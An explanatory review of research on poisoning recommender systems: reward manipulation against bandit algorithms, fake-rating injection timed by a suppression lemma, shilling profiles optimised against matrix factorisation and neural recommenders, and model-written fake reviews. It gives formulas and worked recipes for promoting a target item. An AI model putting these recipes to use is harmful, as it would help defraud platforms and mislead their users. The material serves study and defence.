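
### What if the attacker does not know the algorithm?

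Liu and Shroff designed an online attack that does not depend on how the bandit chooses articles. The attacker keeps his own log of the genuine rewards. When the bandit displays a rival $a$, he subtracts

$$\left[\hat\mu_a - \hat\mu_{a^*} + \beta(N_a) + \beta(N_{a^*})\right]^+,$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ and $\hat\mu_{a^*}$ are the genuine averages of the rival and the target so far, $N_a$ and $N_{a^*}$ are their numbers of displays, and the plus sign means that he subtracts nothing if the result is negative. This is a cautious estimate of the rival's lead. In their simulations, which have two articles and $\sigma = 0.1$, each $\beta$ is 0.31 after one display and 0.05 after a hundred, so he overshoots at first and then settles down.

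They prove that the total change an attacker must make to the rewards grows logarithmically with the number of rounds against any bandit algorithm whose regret is logarithmic, and conclude that no good stochastic bandit algorithm can withstand such an attacker. Because this attacker doesn't know which algorithm the recommender uses, the attack has to alter rewards more than Jun and colleagues' version, which is tailored to the algorithm. Over 100,000 rounds, the total change was slightly larger against $\epsilon$-greedy and much larger against UCB.

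Garcelon and colleagues found a weakness in this argument. The amount subtracted changes as the attacker's estimates improve, so the average rewards the bandit receives also change over time. A regret guarantee that assumes fixed averages no longer applies, and an algorithm could in principle behave differently under attack. Their attack avoids this problem by replacing each rival's reward with random noise whose average is always zero.

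Some learners have guarantees that cover drift. An adversarial bandit algorithm makes no assumption about how rewards are generated, and it does nearly as well as the best single arm would have done on the rewards it received. But this guarantee applies to the recorded rewards, which the attacker controls. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can steer any no-regret algorithm of this kind to the target in $T - o(T)$ of $T$ rounds, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than $T$. It also proves that an attacker who does not know the algorithm cannot improve on this attack by more than a constant factor.

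There is also a limit to how well any learner can resist an attack. According to *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), an attacker with a budget of $C$ can cause regret of order $KC$ in any algorithm with $K$ arms. With 20 articles and a million rounds, a budget of the order of 50,000 would therefore be enough to ruin performance throughout, even against a bandit built to tolerate corrupted rewards. However, this result concerns lost reward, and the attacker may not be able to choose which article is recommended.

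### Bandits that distinguish between readers

Garcelon and colleagues extended the reward attack to linear contextual bandits in which each article has its own set of weights, as on Yahoo's front page. The attacker leaves the target article's rewards alone and replaces every other article's rewards with noise centred on zero. If the target has a positive expected reward for every reader, it then looks like the best choice for all of them, and any no-regret algorithm shifts towards it. According to the abstract, the total change to rewards grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. The explicit bound for LinUCB is somewhat larger, growing with the number of articles, the square of the number of features and the square of that logarithm.

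They tested the attack for a million steps on synthetic problems with ten arms, ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people (the Jester dataset), and film ratings from MovieLens. The attacked algorithms were LinUCB, $\epsilon$-greedy, a linear version of Thompson sampling, and Exp4, an adversarial bandit algorithm that learns which of several advisers to follow. The table shows the target's share of displays with and without the attack.

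| | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinUCB | 8.7% → 99.6% | 2.4% → 86.2% | 2.5% → 93.2% |
| $\epsilon$-greedy | 11.1% → 99.98% | 2.2% → 99.96% | 0.3% → 99.93% |
| Thompson sampling | 9.2% → 97.8% | 2.3% → 78.5% | 3.0% → 84.6% |
| Exp4 | 9.4% → 99.4% | 2.9% → 98.8% | 1.8% → 93.4% |

The attack was least successful against Thompson sampling on Jester, where the site displayed the target in 78.5% of steps according to the paper's detailed results (more than 77% in its text). The attacker replaces a reward every time the site displays something else, so he replaced about 215,000 of the million rewards. Against LinUCB on Jester, he replaced about 138,000. The number of replaced rewards can evidently grow sublinearly and still be large after a million steps. The likely reason is that the bandit had to learn 35 weights for each of 40 jokes, which takes a lot of exploration.

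A second version of the attack, which subtracts only as much as the attacker's estimates require, raised the weakest result to 97.7%. There is no general proof that it works, because the rewards it produces drift. Garcelon and colleagues add that this drift makes the attack easier to detect, whereas the noise attack's rewards look normal unless the site has older data on the same articles for comparison.

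The rewards in these tests were ratings, not clicks. They were scaled to between 0 and 1 with a little random noise added, and for MovieLens a matrix factorisation model generated the underlying ratings. Clicks are noisier, so the bandit would need more exploration and the attacker would need to make more edits.

### Targets that a cheap attack cannot promote

When each article has its own weights, lowering one article's rewards does not affect the estimates for the others. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, studied bandits that instead describe each article by a list of features and learn one set of weights for all articles. Editing one article's reward then changes the predictions for every article with related features. They proved that in some catalogues no attacker with a sublinear budget can promote the target, even against ordinary LinUCB.

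The example has three articles with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the true rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the bandit to display the first article. If he succeeds, the bandit displays it in nearly all $T$ rounds and collects nearly $T$ genuine rewards for it. A sublinear number of edits cannot outweigh those, so the estimate of the second weight settles at its true value of 1. The attacker can still influence the estimate of the first weight, $w$, so the three predicted rewards are $1$, $2 + w$ and $2 - w$. The last two add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and the bandit chooses that article over the target.

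Without the third article, the attack would work because the attacker could lower $w$ to −2, which would reduce the second article's prediction to 0 and leave the target's at 1.

In general, the attacker controls only the part of the weights at right angles to the target's features, because genuine rewards fix the rest. Wang and colleagues prove that an attack can succeed by altering little feedback if and only if some choice of that part, within a limit on the overall size of the weights, gives every rival a predicted reward below the target's true reward. One can check this condition by solving a quadratic program.

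If the target's true reward is positive and we ignore the size limit, the target is safe from promotion exactly when some weighted average of the rivals' feature lists equals the target's own list multiplied by a number that is at least 1. In the example, the two rivals' lists average to (0, 2), which is twice the target's list.

This protection depends on how the site prepares its features. If it scales every article's feature vector to the same length, the attacker can make each rival's reward proportional to its similarity to the target. No rival is as similar to the target as the target is to itself, so a target with a positive reward always wins. Wang and colleagues scaled the features this way in their simulations and redrew each random problem until it was attackable. Their results therefore confirm that the attack works when the theory predicts it will, but do not show how many real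 catalogues are protected.

This assumes that the attacker knows the true weights. Otherwise, he must first make the target look best for a while to observe its genuine rewards before he can check whether the attack is possible. The total amount by which he alters rewards over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ against LinUCB and $T^{4/5}$ against Robust Phase Elimination, a bandit designed for corrupted rewards. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these totals are about 32,000 and 63,000 for a million rounds. The switch between the two stages also changes the pattern of rewards, which a site could test for.

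The related impossibility result by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues covers linear Markov decision processes, in which each choice also affects the situation the system faces next.

### Clicks on a ranked list

Search engines and shops usually display ordered lists, which make clicks harder to interpret. If a user does not click the fifth item, she may have disliked it or may never have looked that far down. Zuo and colleagues attacked UCB rankers under two common models of clicking. In the position-based model, the chance that she looks at an item depends on its place in the list. In the cascade model, she reads from the top and stops at the first item she clicks. They also give a strategy that works against any ranking algorithm under a more general click model. In each case, the ranker selects the target $T - o(T)$ times over $T$ rounds, while the total amount of feedback the attacker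 alters grows more slowly than $T$.

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with two other attacks. One works against any no-regret ranker, and the other alters clicks to manipulate two ranking algorithms, BatchRank and TopRank. The paper cautions that simple click changes give an attacker only imprecise control if he does not know how readers behave. Both attacks promote a single item, and the paper leaves open whether an attacker could dictate the whole list.

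### Could anyone intercept every reward?

The objection that outsiders cannot keep overwriting real users' feedback is strongest against these round-by-round attacks. Garcelon and colleagues concede that their reward attack may be hardly feasible in practice because authentication and encryption usually protect the channels involved. Zeng and colleagues argue that keeping access throughout learning may be difficult or impossible.

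Jun and colleagues considered a different point of entry, inside the company's systems. Large sites split the work among several machines: one displays the article, another matches the click to the display, and a third trains the bandit. An attacker who controls the matching step, or the link to the training machine, can see and change every reward without touching a reader's connection. An intruder who edits the log every night could run the same attack in batches, but would also need internal access.

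In the two-article example, the attacker makes only 124 edits in a million rounds, but he needs that access throughout because the bandit's choices determine when he must act. After the millionth round, the bandit next displays the rival within about 120,000 rounds. If the attacker has lost his access by then, a genuine reward enters the record. A typical one raises the rival's average by about 0.006, while the extra display lowers its bonus by only 0.002. The bandit therefore displays the rival again, collects another genuine reward, and soon returns to the article that readers prefer.

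## Can an attacker succeed by adding fake feedback without altering anyone else's?

An attacker using only fake accounts can often succeed. To promote an item, the attacker gives competing items so much bad feedback that the recommender stops trying them. The recommender's exploration rule can then keep it from showing those items for millions of rounds, so the attacker doesn't need the lasting access that round-by-round attacks require. Zeng and colleagues calculated how many fake records this takes against bandit algorithms that ignore context. The number is small when feedback is consistent and the promoted item is already fairly popular, but it can be very large when the feedback is clicks and the item is an unpopular article.

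### What a fake record does

A fake record pairs an arm with a valid reward. The learner processes it like any other record, updating the arm's average and adding one to both the arm's count and the round count, so the number of rounds $T$ includes the fake ones. The cost of a fake record is the distance between its reward and the arm's true average. An attack succeeds under the same two long-run conditions as before.

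An attacker who can only add fake feedback cannot erase a good rating, whereas the attacker Jun and colleagues studied overwrites rewards as they arrive. He has to add enough low ratings to outweigh the good one, and he cannot do that with a single rating of minus 50. He may also have to spread the fake ratings out to avoid notice. But he can rate a rival item that the site has not shown for weeks, and each fake rating shrinks that item's uncertainty bonus, which overwriting a reward does not do.

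An attacker's freedom to choose which items receive fake feedback depends on the site. A restaurant app may accept a review of any restaurant from any account. A news site with one featured slot records a response only to the article it displayed, so a fake reader has to wait for the site to display the article the attacker wants to target.

### The suppression lemma

The attack rests on a benchmark that the target's average will almost certainly stay above. For a target arm $a^*$ at round $t$, the benchmark is

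$$\hat\ell(t) = \hat\mu_{a^*}(t) - 2\beta(N_{a^*}(t)) - 3\sigma\delta_0.$$

Here $\hat\mu_{a^*}$ is the target's average reward so far, $N_{a^*}$ is its number of displays, and $\beta$ is the same limit on random error that Jun and colleagues use. The attacker chooses the positive number $\delta_0$. Zeng and colleagues prove that if a rival $a$ has an average at or below the benchmark, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ UCB will not choose it again before round

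$$e^{N_a(t)\,\delta_0^2}.$$

The rival's average and count don't change while the site isn't showing it. Its bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/N_a}$, stays below $3\sigma\delta_0$ until the round in the formula, so its score stays below $\hat\mu_{a^*} - 2\beta$. The target's average is very unlikely to fall that far, and the target's own bonus adds to its lead.

Suppose a site recommends one of two films and records ratings from 0 to 1. The ratings are unusually consistent, with $\sigma = 0.1$. The site has shown the rival 100 times, with an average rating of 0.8, and the target 10 times, with an average of 0.65. UCB would divide the displays in about this way. With $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance $2\beta$ is about 0.275. If the attacker chooses $\delta_0 = 0.25$, the last term is 0.075, and the benchmark is 0.65 − 0.275 − 0.075 = 0.3.

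### How many fake ratings?

The attacker gives the rival the lowest valid reward, $r_{\min}$, as many times as it takes to pull its average down to the benchmark. That number is

$$n_a = \left\lceil \frac{\hat\mu_a - \hat\ell}{\hat\ell - r_{\min}}\, N_a \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The numerator is how far the average has to fall, and the denominator is how far each fake rating lies below the benchmark. With 100 genuine ratings averaging 0.8, a benchmark of 0.3 and a lowest rating of 0, the fraction is 0.5/0.3, so the attacker needs 167 zeros. The rival's average becomes 80/267, or 0.2996.

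An attacker who could overwrite all 100 ratings would lower the average by subtracting 0.5 from each. If the site accepted any number as a rating, adding one fake rating of −49.7 would have much the same effect.

| | Add 167 zeros | Add one rating of −49.7 | Overwrite 100 ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival's average afterwards | 0.2996 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rival's number of records | 267 | 101 | 100 |
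| Total change to the feedback | 134 | 50.5 | 50 |
| Round until which the lemma keeps the rival out | about 18 million | about 550 | about 520 |

Fake zero ratings demand the most from the attacker, but their effect is guaranteed to last by far the longest, because the guaranteed period grows exponentially with the number of records. An attacker who overwrites ratings would have to return and push the average lower.

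The number of fake ratings needed rises steeply as the benchmark approaches the lowest rating. The attacker would need 700 zeros with a benchmark of 0.1 and 1,500 with a benchmark of 0.05. The number also grows in proportion to how many genuine ratings the rival has, so an attacker who waits until the rival has 10,000 needs a hundred times as many fakes.

### One batch or many small ones

In the simplest attack, Simultaneous Injection, the attacker waits until the site has shown a rival $\ln T/\delta_0^2$ times and then submits all the fake ratings for that rival at once. For a million rounds and $\delta_0 = 0.25$, the attacker waits for 222 displays. This is longer than necessary because the fake ratings also count towards the total that the lemma requires. In the film example, 100 displays would be enough. The attacker repeats this once for each rival. Both the number of rounds lost to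 rivals and the total amount of fake feedback grow only logarithmically with $T$.

A larger $\delta_0$ lets the attacker attack earlier but lowers the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues note that setting $\delta_0$ near $\sqrt{\ln T}$ reduces the attack cost to the order of $\sqrt{\ln T}$, which matches Zuo's lower bound for attacks on UCB. But in practice this doesn't work when ratings have a minimum. With a million rounds in the film example, $3\sigma\delta_0$ would be 1.1, which is more than the full range of the rating scale.

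A sudden run of 167 zeros might trigger an alarm. In Periodic Bounded Injection, the attacker submits at most $f$ fake ratings for a rival at a time, then waits $R_a$ rounds before the next batch. The waiting time is

$$R_a = \min_c \; \frac{1}{c}\left(e^{Q(c)^2 (N_a + fc)} - t\right) - f,$$

where $c$ counts the batches. To get $Q(c)$, take the target's safe lower limit, $\hat\mu_{a^*} - 2\beta$, subtract the rival's average after $c$ batches, and divide by $3\sigma$. The idea is that each batch keeps the rival out of sight until the next one arrives.

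This works only if the first batch takes the rival's average below the target's lower limit. Otherwise the gap has the wrong sign, but the formula still gives a long wait because it squares $Q$. In the film example, that limit is 0.375. Five zeros lower the rival's average only from 0.80 to 0.76, so the site would soon show it again. The first batch would need about 145 of the 167 zeros to keep the rival out for even a few hundred rounds. Small batches may still succeed, as they did in the experiments, but the lemma does not explain why.

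### Thompson sampling and ε-greedy

The same approach works on any learner that gives up on an arm that keeps looking bad. Zeng and colleagues call a learner suppression-bounded if, once an arm's average stays below the best arm's, the learner chooses it at most $B_a$ more times. The attacker then needs

$$n_a > \frac{U_a - L}{L - r_{\min}}\,(N_a + B_a)$$

fake records at the lowest reward. $U_a$ is a cautious upper limit on the rival's average, $\hat\mu_a + 2\beta(N_a)$, and $L$ is the target's lower limit. The extra $B_a$ is there because each future display may bring in another good rating, and the attacker has to outvote those in advance.

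For $\epsilon$-greedy, $B_a$ is the expected number of random picks of arm $a$ plus an allowance for chance. On a site with 20 articles and a million rounds, if the probability of a random pick in round $s$ falls as $20/s$, each rival gets about 12 random displays and $B_a$ is about 26. If the site always picks at random 10% of the time, each rival gets about 5,000 random displays and $B_a$ is about 5,250. The attacker then needs thousands of fake records per rival, and the number grows in proportion to $T$.

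Thompson sampling relies on random draws, so a rival can occasionally win by chance. Zeng and colleagues' tailored version of the attack lowers the benchmark further to make this unlikely. Their general bound also covers Thompson sampling, with a $B_a$ that grows logarithmically with $T$, but it contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give a specific number of fake records.

### How low must the lowest reward be?

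The attacker can pull a rival's average down to the benchmark only if the benchmark is above the lowest valid reward. To guarantee this from the start, Zeng and colleagues assume that

$$r_{\min} \le \mu_{a^*} - 3\beta(1) - 3\sigma\delta_0,$$

where $\mu_{a^*}$ is the target's true average. This is a severe condition. With ten arms and $\delta = 0.05$, $3\beta(1)$ is about $10.8\sigma$, so the target's true average has to be almost eleven standard deviations above the floor. A click is either 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is fixed by the click rate, and the condition holds only if more than 99% of readers click the target. Even the film example fails it.

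Zeng and colleagues add that a weaker condition is enough. When the attacker injects the fake feedback, $r_{\min}$ must be below $\hat\mu_{a^*}(t) - 2\beta(N_{a^*}(t))$ by some fixed amount, however small. The attacker can therefore wait until the site has shown the target often enough to shrink $\beta$. The film example meets the weaker condition after ten displays.

When the feedback is clicks, the condition can take impractically long to hold. Suppose 20% of readers click the rival and 10% click the target, with $\sigma = 0.5$. The target needs about 4,300 displays before the condition holds, and UCB shows the worse article so rarely that reaching that number would take more than 200 million rounds. The attack might work much sooner, because $\beta$ is a conservative bound, but the proof does not cover that case.

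### Films and simulated rewards

Zeng and colleagues tested the attacks on UCB with MovieLens data. In each trial they chose ten films at random from the thousand most popular, used the rate at which users interacted with each film as its reward, and made the least popular film the target. They report that the attacks that followed the theory were all highly effective. When the attacker used the same number of fake records as the one-off attack but submitted them at random times, UCB did not settle on the target. The formula for $n_a$ suggests that this is because the other films already have thousands of genuine records by the time the late fakes arrive, and there are too few early fakes to change what the site shows.

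The periodic attack used batches of up to five fake records and did at least as well as the one-off attack, at a similar or lower attack cost. An attack with one fake record per rival had the lowest attack cost, but the attacker could set its rewards as low as they liked, so it does not show what fake accounts could do on a real site.

In simulations of Thompson sampling, ten arms had average rewards ranging from 0.9 down to 0.45. Over a million rounds, the learner chose the worst arm 99.99% of the time after an average of 17.65 fake records, about two for each of the other nine arms.

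That number is misleadingly small because it relies on fake rewards below zero. By the time of the attack, each rival had about 14 genuine rewards, and two zeros would have lowered a typical rival's average only from 0.70 to 0.61. To get the rivals below the target's 0.45, the fake rewards must have averaged about −1.3 or less. Genuine rewards in this test rarely strayed more than 0.15 from an arm's average, so a simple range check would have caught the fakes. If rewards could not go below zero, the attacker would have needed at least 70 fake records. That is still tiny compared with a million rounds, but clicks at these averages can be about ten times noisier than the simulated rewards.

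### Praising the target instead

Sellers often promote their own product instead of attacking every competitor. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. The paper's theory shows that if the target's true reward is close to the minimum, an attacker who acts only before launch cannot succeed just by lowering rivals' estimated rewards and must also praise the target. In that case, the most efficient attack on UCB uses about two-thirds of its fake records for praise.

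The two-thirds share comes from a trade-off in $\rho$, which is how far above the floor the attacker holds the target's average. Genuine bad ratings keep pulling that average down, so the number of fake good ratings must grow in proportion to $\rho T$. But with a higher $\rho$, the rivals' bonuses don't have to shrink as much, so the number of fake bad ratings falls as $1/\rho^2$. Raising $\rho$ by 1% therefore adds 1% to the fake good ratings and removes 2% of the fake bad ones. The total is lowest when the number added equals the number removed, which happens when there are twice as many fake good ratings as fake bad ones. The split is the same for Thompson sampling, but it is half and half in the attack on $\epsilon$-greedy, where the number of fake bad ratings falls only as $1/\rho$.

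The test again used MovieLens, counting ratings of four stars or more as 1 and lower ratings as 0. The target was *Glitter*, which scored 1 in only 1.6% of its ratings, and its rivals were heavily rated films. The attacker with fake accounts got UCB to choose *Glitter* in every round after launch. In this case, that attacker did better than one inside the system who could change every rival's reward to zero as it arrived but could not raise the target's rewards. Under the second attack, with ten films and a million rounds, UCB still chose other films nearly half the time, because a rival whose average is zero is only 0.016 behind *Glitter* and UCB needs a great many displays to detect such a small difference.

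He needed many fake ratings, though. For ten films and a million rounds, the paper's formula gives about 90,000 fake good ratings for *Glitter* and about 4,100 fake bad ones for each rival, which together make up 13% of the whole history. The calculation assumes that the site starts with only a handful of genuine ratings per film (five in the test). More genuine data would make the averages harder to move, although it would also shrink the rivals' bonuses without any effort from the attacker.

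### What the model leaves out

Both papers study a learner that accepts every valid record. It has no user accounts, so it cannot detect that one person submitted 167 ratings or that 167 new users all disliked the same film. In the film example, the fake ratings outnumber the genuine ones and are all zeros, while real viewers rated the film about 0.8.

A site that gave less weight to new users' ratings would force the attacker to submit more of them. At one-tenth of the normal weight, he would need 1,667 zeros instead of 167. He could instead age his accounts or pay established users, as the Amazon sellers did, but that costs more per rating.

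The attacker also has to know the current averages and counts to time the attack and calculate its size. Many review sites publish both, but a news site has no reason to publish its click rates.

The lemma also assumes that nobody rates a film the site is not recommending, but on a real site people find films through search or friends. After the 167 zeros, about 620 unprompted ratings averaging 0.8 would bring the rival's average level with the target's, and the site would recommend the rival again well before that because of its bonus. The attacker could prevent this by adding more zeros, but then he would have to keep watching the site.

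Zeng and colleagues leave contextual bandits for later work. In that setting, a fake account would need a profile as well as a rating, and the rating would count most for readers with similar profiles.

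## How well do fake user profiles work against rating-based and neural recommenders?

Fake profiles work much better in some tests than in others. In one published test, 58 fake accounts got an item shown to about 2,600 real users. In another, about 300 fake accounts reached only about 60.

These recommenders rely on users with similar tastes, so a fake account needs believable tastes as well as a high rating for the item the attacker wants to promote. Researchers call the use of such accounts a shilling attack, after the shill who poses as a satisfied customer. The attacker usually controls only the fake accounts.

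### How a fake profile reaches real users

Each fake account gives the target item the highest rating and rates some other items, called fillers. The fillers make the account look like a normal user and determine which real users the recommender compares it with.

In matrix factorisation, user $u$'s list of numbers $x_u$ and item $i$'s list $y_i$ combine to give the predicted rating $x_u^\top y_i$. In the notation of Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, the program chooses the lists that minimise

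$$\sum_{(u,i)} \left(r_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \|x_u\|_2^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|_2^2\right),$$

where the first sum covers every rating $r_{ui}$ in the table. If we hold the users' lists fixed, the best list for the target item $t$ is

$$y_t = \left(\lambda I + \sum_u x_u x_u^\top\right)^{-1} \sum_u r_{ut}\, x_u,$$

with both sums running over the people who rated it. This is the same ridge regression that LinUCB uses, with the user's list in place of the context and the rating in place of the reward. The attacker influences both for his own accounts, because the fillers shape the list and he chooses the rating.

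Suppose a book site has learned the list (1, 0) for science-fiction fans and (0, 1) for romance fans, and $\lambda = 1$. Only romance fans have rated a new novel, so its predicted rating for science-fiction fans is zero. The attacker creates four accounts that rate science-fiction books as those fans do and give the novel five stars. The prediction for every science-fiction fan becomes 20/5 = 4. Four accounts with romance fans' tastes would not have changed that prediction.

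If 400 science-fiction fans had already given the novel an average of two stars, the same four accounts would raise the prediction only from 2.00 to 2.02. The attacker would need 804 accounts to raise it to 4.

In real systems, the program also relearns the users' lists, and the novel has to outrank thousands of other books to reach anyone's top ten.

### From simple recipes to optimised ratings

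Lam and Riedl tested two kinds of fake profiles in an early systematic study, *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004). In the random attack, the fake accounts rate randomly chosen filler items close to the site's overall average. In the average attack, they rate each filler item close to its own average, so the attacker has to know those averages. The later bandwagon attack uses popular items as fillers because many real users have rated them too.

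These recipes are not tailored to how the recommender calculates its predictions. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that they work mainly on older systems that look for users with similar ratings, and that they transfer poorly to systems that look for similar items.

In 2016, Bo Li and colleagues published an attack designed for matrix factorisation. They treated the choice of fake ratings $\tilde R$ as an optimisation problem with two levels:

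$$\max_{\tilde R} \; U(\hat X, \hat Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\hat X, \hat Y) = \arg\min_{X,Y} L(R, \tilde R; X, Y).$$

The lower level is the site's ordinary training on the real ratings $R$ and the fake ones, where $L$ is the error defined above. The upper level is the attacker's search for the fake ratings that lead this training to the result he values most, as measured by $U$. He proceeds roughly like this:

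1. He gives the fake accounts some starting ratings and trains his own copy of the recommender on all the ratings, real and fake.
2. He works out how a slight change in each fake rating would change the trained model's predictions.
3. He adjusts every fake rating a little in the direction that helps him, keeps it within the valid range, and trains again.
4. When he has finished adjusting, he rounds the ratings to whole stars.

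Step 2 is the difficult one. The intruder in Ma and colleagues' attack could use a formula to calculate the bandit's weights directly from the rewards. Matrix factorisation has no such formula, because the users' lists and the items' lists depend on each other. Retraining the model for every possible change would take far too long.

The way round this is to use the equations that hold when training has finished. At that point, no small change to any list would reduce the error further. The attacker assumes that this remains true after a tiny change in a fake rating, and solves for the resulting change in the lists. In Fang and colleagues' version, which follows the same approach, the change in item $i$'s list per unit change in the fake rating $w_{vi}$ is

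$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial w_{vi}} = \left(\lambda I + \sum_u x_u x_u^\top + z z^\top\right)^{-1} z,$$

where $z$ is the fake account's own list. The matrix grows as more people rate the item, so each fake rating then has less effect.

The 2016 attack assumes that the attacker has all the ratings and knows the model and its parameters. Its objective was also not ideal for promoting an item. Fang and colleagues point out that it tries to change predictions throughout the table, whereas a seller cares about the short list each user sees. An item's predicted rating can rise from two stars to four without putting it in anyone's top ten.

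### How far can 58 accounts reach?

Fang and colleagues aimed directly at the hit rate, which is the share of real users whose recommendations include the target item. The hit rate changes in jumps, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. For each item $i$ in a user's current top ten, they add

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r_{ui} - \hat r_{ut})/b}}, \qquad b = 0.01,$$

to the attacker's loss, where $\hat r_{ui}$ and $\hat r_{ut}$ are her predicted ratings for that item and for the target. With such a small $b$, the term is close to 1 if the item is ahead of the target and close to 0 if it is behind. The sum therefore roughly counts the items that the target still has to overtake.

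The attacker builds the fake accounts one at a time. For each account, he finds the ratings that minimise the loss and keeps the 20 highest-rated items as fillers. He then replaces the fillers' optimised ratings with new ones drawn around each item's real average, as in the average attack, so that the account looks more normal.

The main test used 504,713 Yelp ratings by 11,534 users of 25,229 businesses. The attacker knew all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings. Without an attack, a randomly chosen target business appeared in the top-ten lists of 0.15% of users, or about 17 people. When the attacker added 58 fake accounts, equal to 0.5% of the real users, the business appeared in the lists of 22.6% of users, or about 2,600 people.

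| Fake accounts on Yelp | 35 (0.3%) | 58 (0.5%) | 115 (1%) | 577 (5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate, 2016 attack | 2.2% | 16.2% | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Hit rate, Fang and colleagues | 6.4% | 22.6% | 44.2% | 68.1% |

With 35 accounts, the newer attack is nearly three times as effective as the older one, but with 577 it is hardly better. The older attack would also have produced most of the 150-fold increase.

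The attack was larger than the 0.5% figure implies. The average business in this dataset has only 20 ratings, so 58 five-star ratings would make up about three-quarters of its total. Businesses with thousands of genuine ratings should be much harder to promote, as the book example suggests.

Fang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only some of the ratings and did not know how many numbers the model used to represent each user and item. The attack still worked, and it worked better when the attacker had more ratings. When the site filtered out suspected fake accounts, the hit rate with 58 fake accounts fell to 4.7%.

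Fake profiles also work against graph-based recommenders, so matrix factorisation isn't unusually fragile. In 2018, Fang and colleagues attacked recommenders that treat the ratings as a graph, with a link between each user and every item she has rated. Such a recommender models a random walk along the links that starts at the user and occasionally returns to her, and it recommends the items the walk visits most often. A fake account that rates both the target item and well-connected items adds new routes to the target. On Yelp, adding fake accounts equal to 0.5% of the users raised the target's hit rate from 0.23% to 13.6%.

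### Do neural networks make the attack harder?

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that combines matrix factorisation with several neural layers. Retraining a neural recommender each time the attacker adjusts the fake ratings would take too long, so they trained a "poison model" that imitates a recommender that has already been attacked. They used its predictions of each fake user's ratings to choose that user's filler items.

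Fake accounts equal to 5% of the users made unpopular items on the music site Last.fm reach about 52.6 times more people. But an unpopular item starts with almost no recommendations, so even a large multiple can mean few people. On MovieLens-1M, which has about 6,000 users, the same share of fake accounts, about 300, gave randomly chosen items a hit rate of 0.99%, or about 60 people.

The Yelp attack reached far more people with far fewer accounts, and it isn't clear why. The neural network may be part of the reason, and so may the data. MovieLens-1M has about 250 ratings per film, so each film competes with many others that the recommender already has a lot of data on. Running the same attack on both kinds of model with the same data would separate the two explanations, but neither paper includes that test.

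Huang and colleagues' attack lost little effectiveness when the attacker had less information. An attacker with only 30% of the MovieLens-1M ratings still achieved a hit rate of 0.92%. In a test on the smaller MovieLens-100K dataset, where the attacker had to guess the network's design, randomly chosen target items still reached about 5.5 times more people. This matters because many sites publish their users' ratings but keep their models secret.

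Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning try to maximise the response over a series of recommendations, so the order of a user's actions matters. *PARL* (2024) attacks them with fake user histories. It tries to raise the target item's rank while keeping the other items' ranks fixed, and arranges the items in an order that a real user might follow. The paper reports that this worked on three real datasets and was harder to detect. The attacker chooses both the events and their order, but still only on his own accounts.

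### Using a second item as a bridge

On a site with a million users, an attack at the 0.5% level needs 5,000 fake accounts to go undetected. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the share of fake accounts to between 0.05% and 0.1% of users. They describe 1% as the usual minimum in earlier work, although Fang and colleagues had already raised the hit rate on Yelp to 6.4% with fake accounts equal to 0.3% of users.

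They promote the target through a second item, called the trigger item, that the intended audience will accept more readily. If the attacker wants to sell an obscure cookbook to thriller readers, he might choose a thriller as the trigger. His fake accounts interact with both books, so the recommender learns to associate them. Boosting the thriller among thriller readers then also boosts the cookbook.

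To find a good trigger, the attacker trains a substitute recommender on whatever data he can get. For each candidate item, he runs a single step of an attack that promotes it, and chooses the item for which that step makes the most progress. He then adjusts the rest of the fake profiles to minimise

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{target}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{trigger}},$$

where each $L$ is lower when the audience is more likely to see that item, and $\alpha = 0.5$ by default.

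The attacker has half of the users' records and does not know the site's model. In a test on Amazon book data with 21,965 users, the attack targeted a group of readers with similar tastes. Ten fake accounts raised the hit rate, the share of the group with the promoted book in their top 20 recommendations, from zero to 1.14% when the site used the same type of model as the attacker's substitute. The hit rate was 0.76% for each of two neural recommenders of other types. The reported percentages for this group are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that it had about 1,050 readers. The book would then have appeared in the top 20 for about twelve of them, or eight when the models differed.

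That attack reached roughly one reader per fake account, whereas Fang and colleagues reached about 45 users per account on Yelp. Their attacker knew everything about the recommender, so the comparison favors them. Still, using few fake accounts is little evidence of an effective attack if it reaches just as few people.

Two details weaken the evidence further. On MovieLens-1M, the attack raised one recommender's hit rate by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, less than the difference between two runs without an attack (6.4% and 7.0%). The comparison with a direct attack is also inconsistent. Two tests on the book data used the same recommender, the same number of fake accounts and randomly chosen readers, but the direct attack's hit rate was zero in the first and 0.31% in the second. The indirect attack did better in both, but in the second its hit rate of 0.74% was only about 2.4 times as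 high.

Mao and colleagues say their results do not show how well the attack would work on a large commercial platform, where the attacker would also have to create accounts and get past fraud checks.

### Writing the reviews too

Many recommenders now learn from the text of reviews as well as from star ratings. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that earlier attacks mostly ignored this text. RAGAN, an attack by Yang and colleagues, uses a model trained on text and images to write a review for each fake rating. It retrieves suitable examples for the model to imitate, then adjusts the style of the review.

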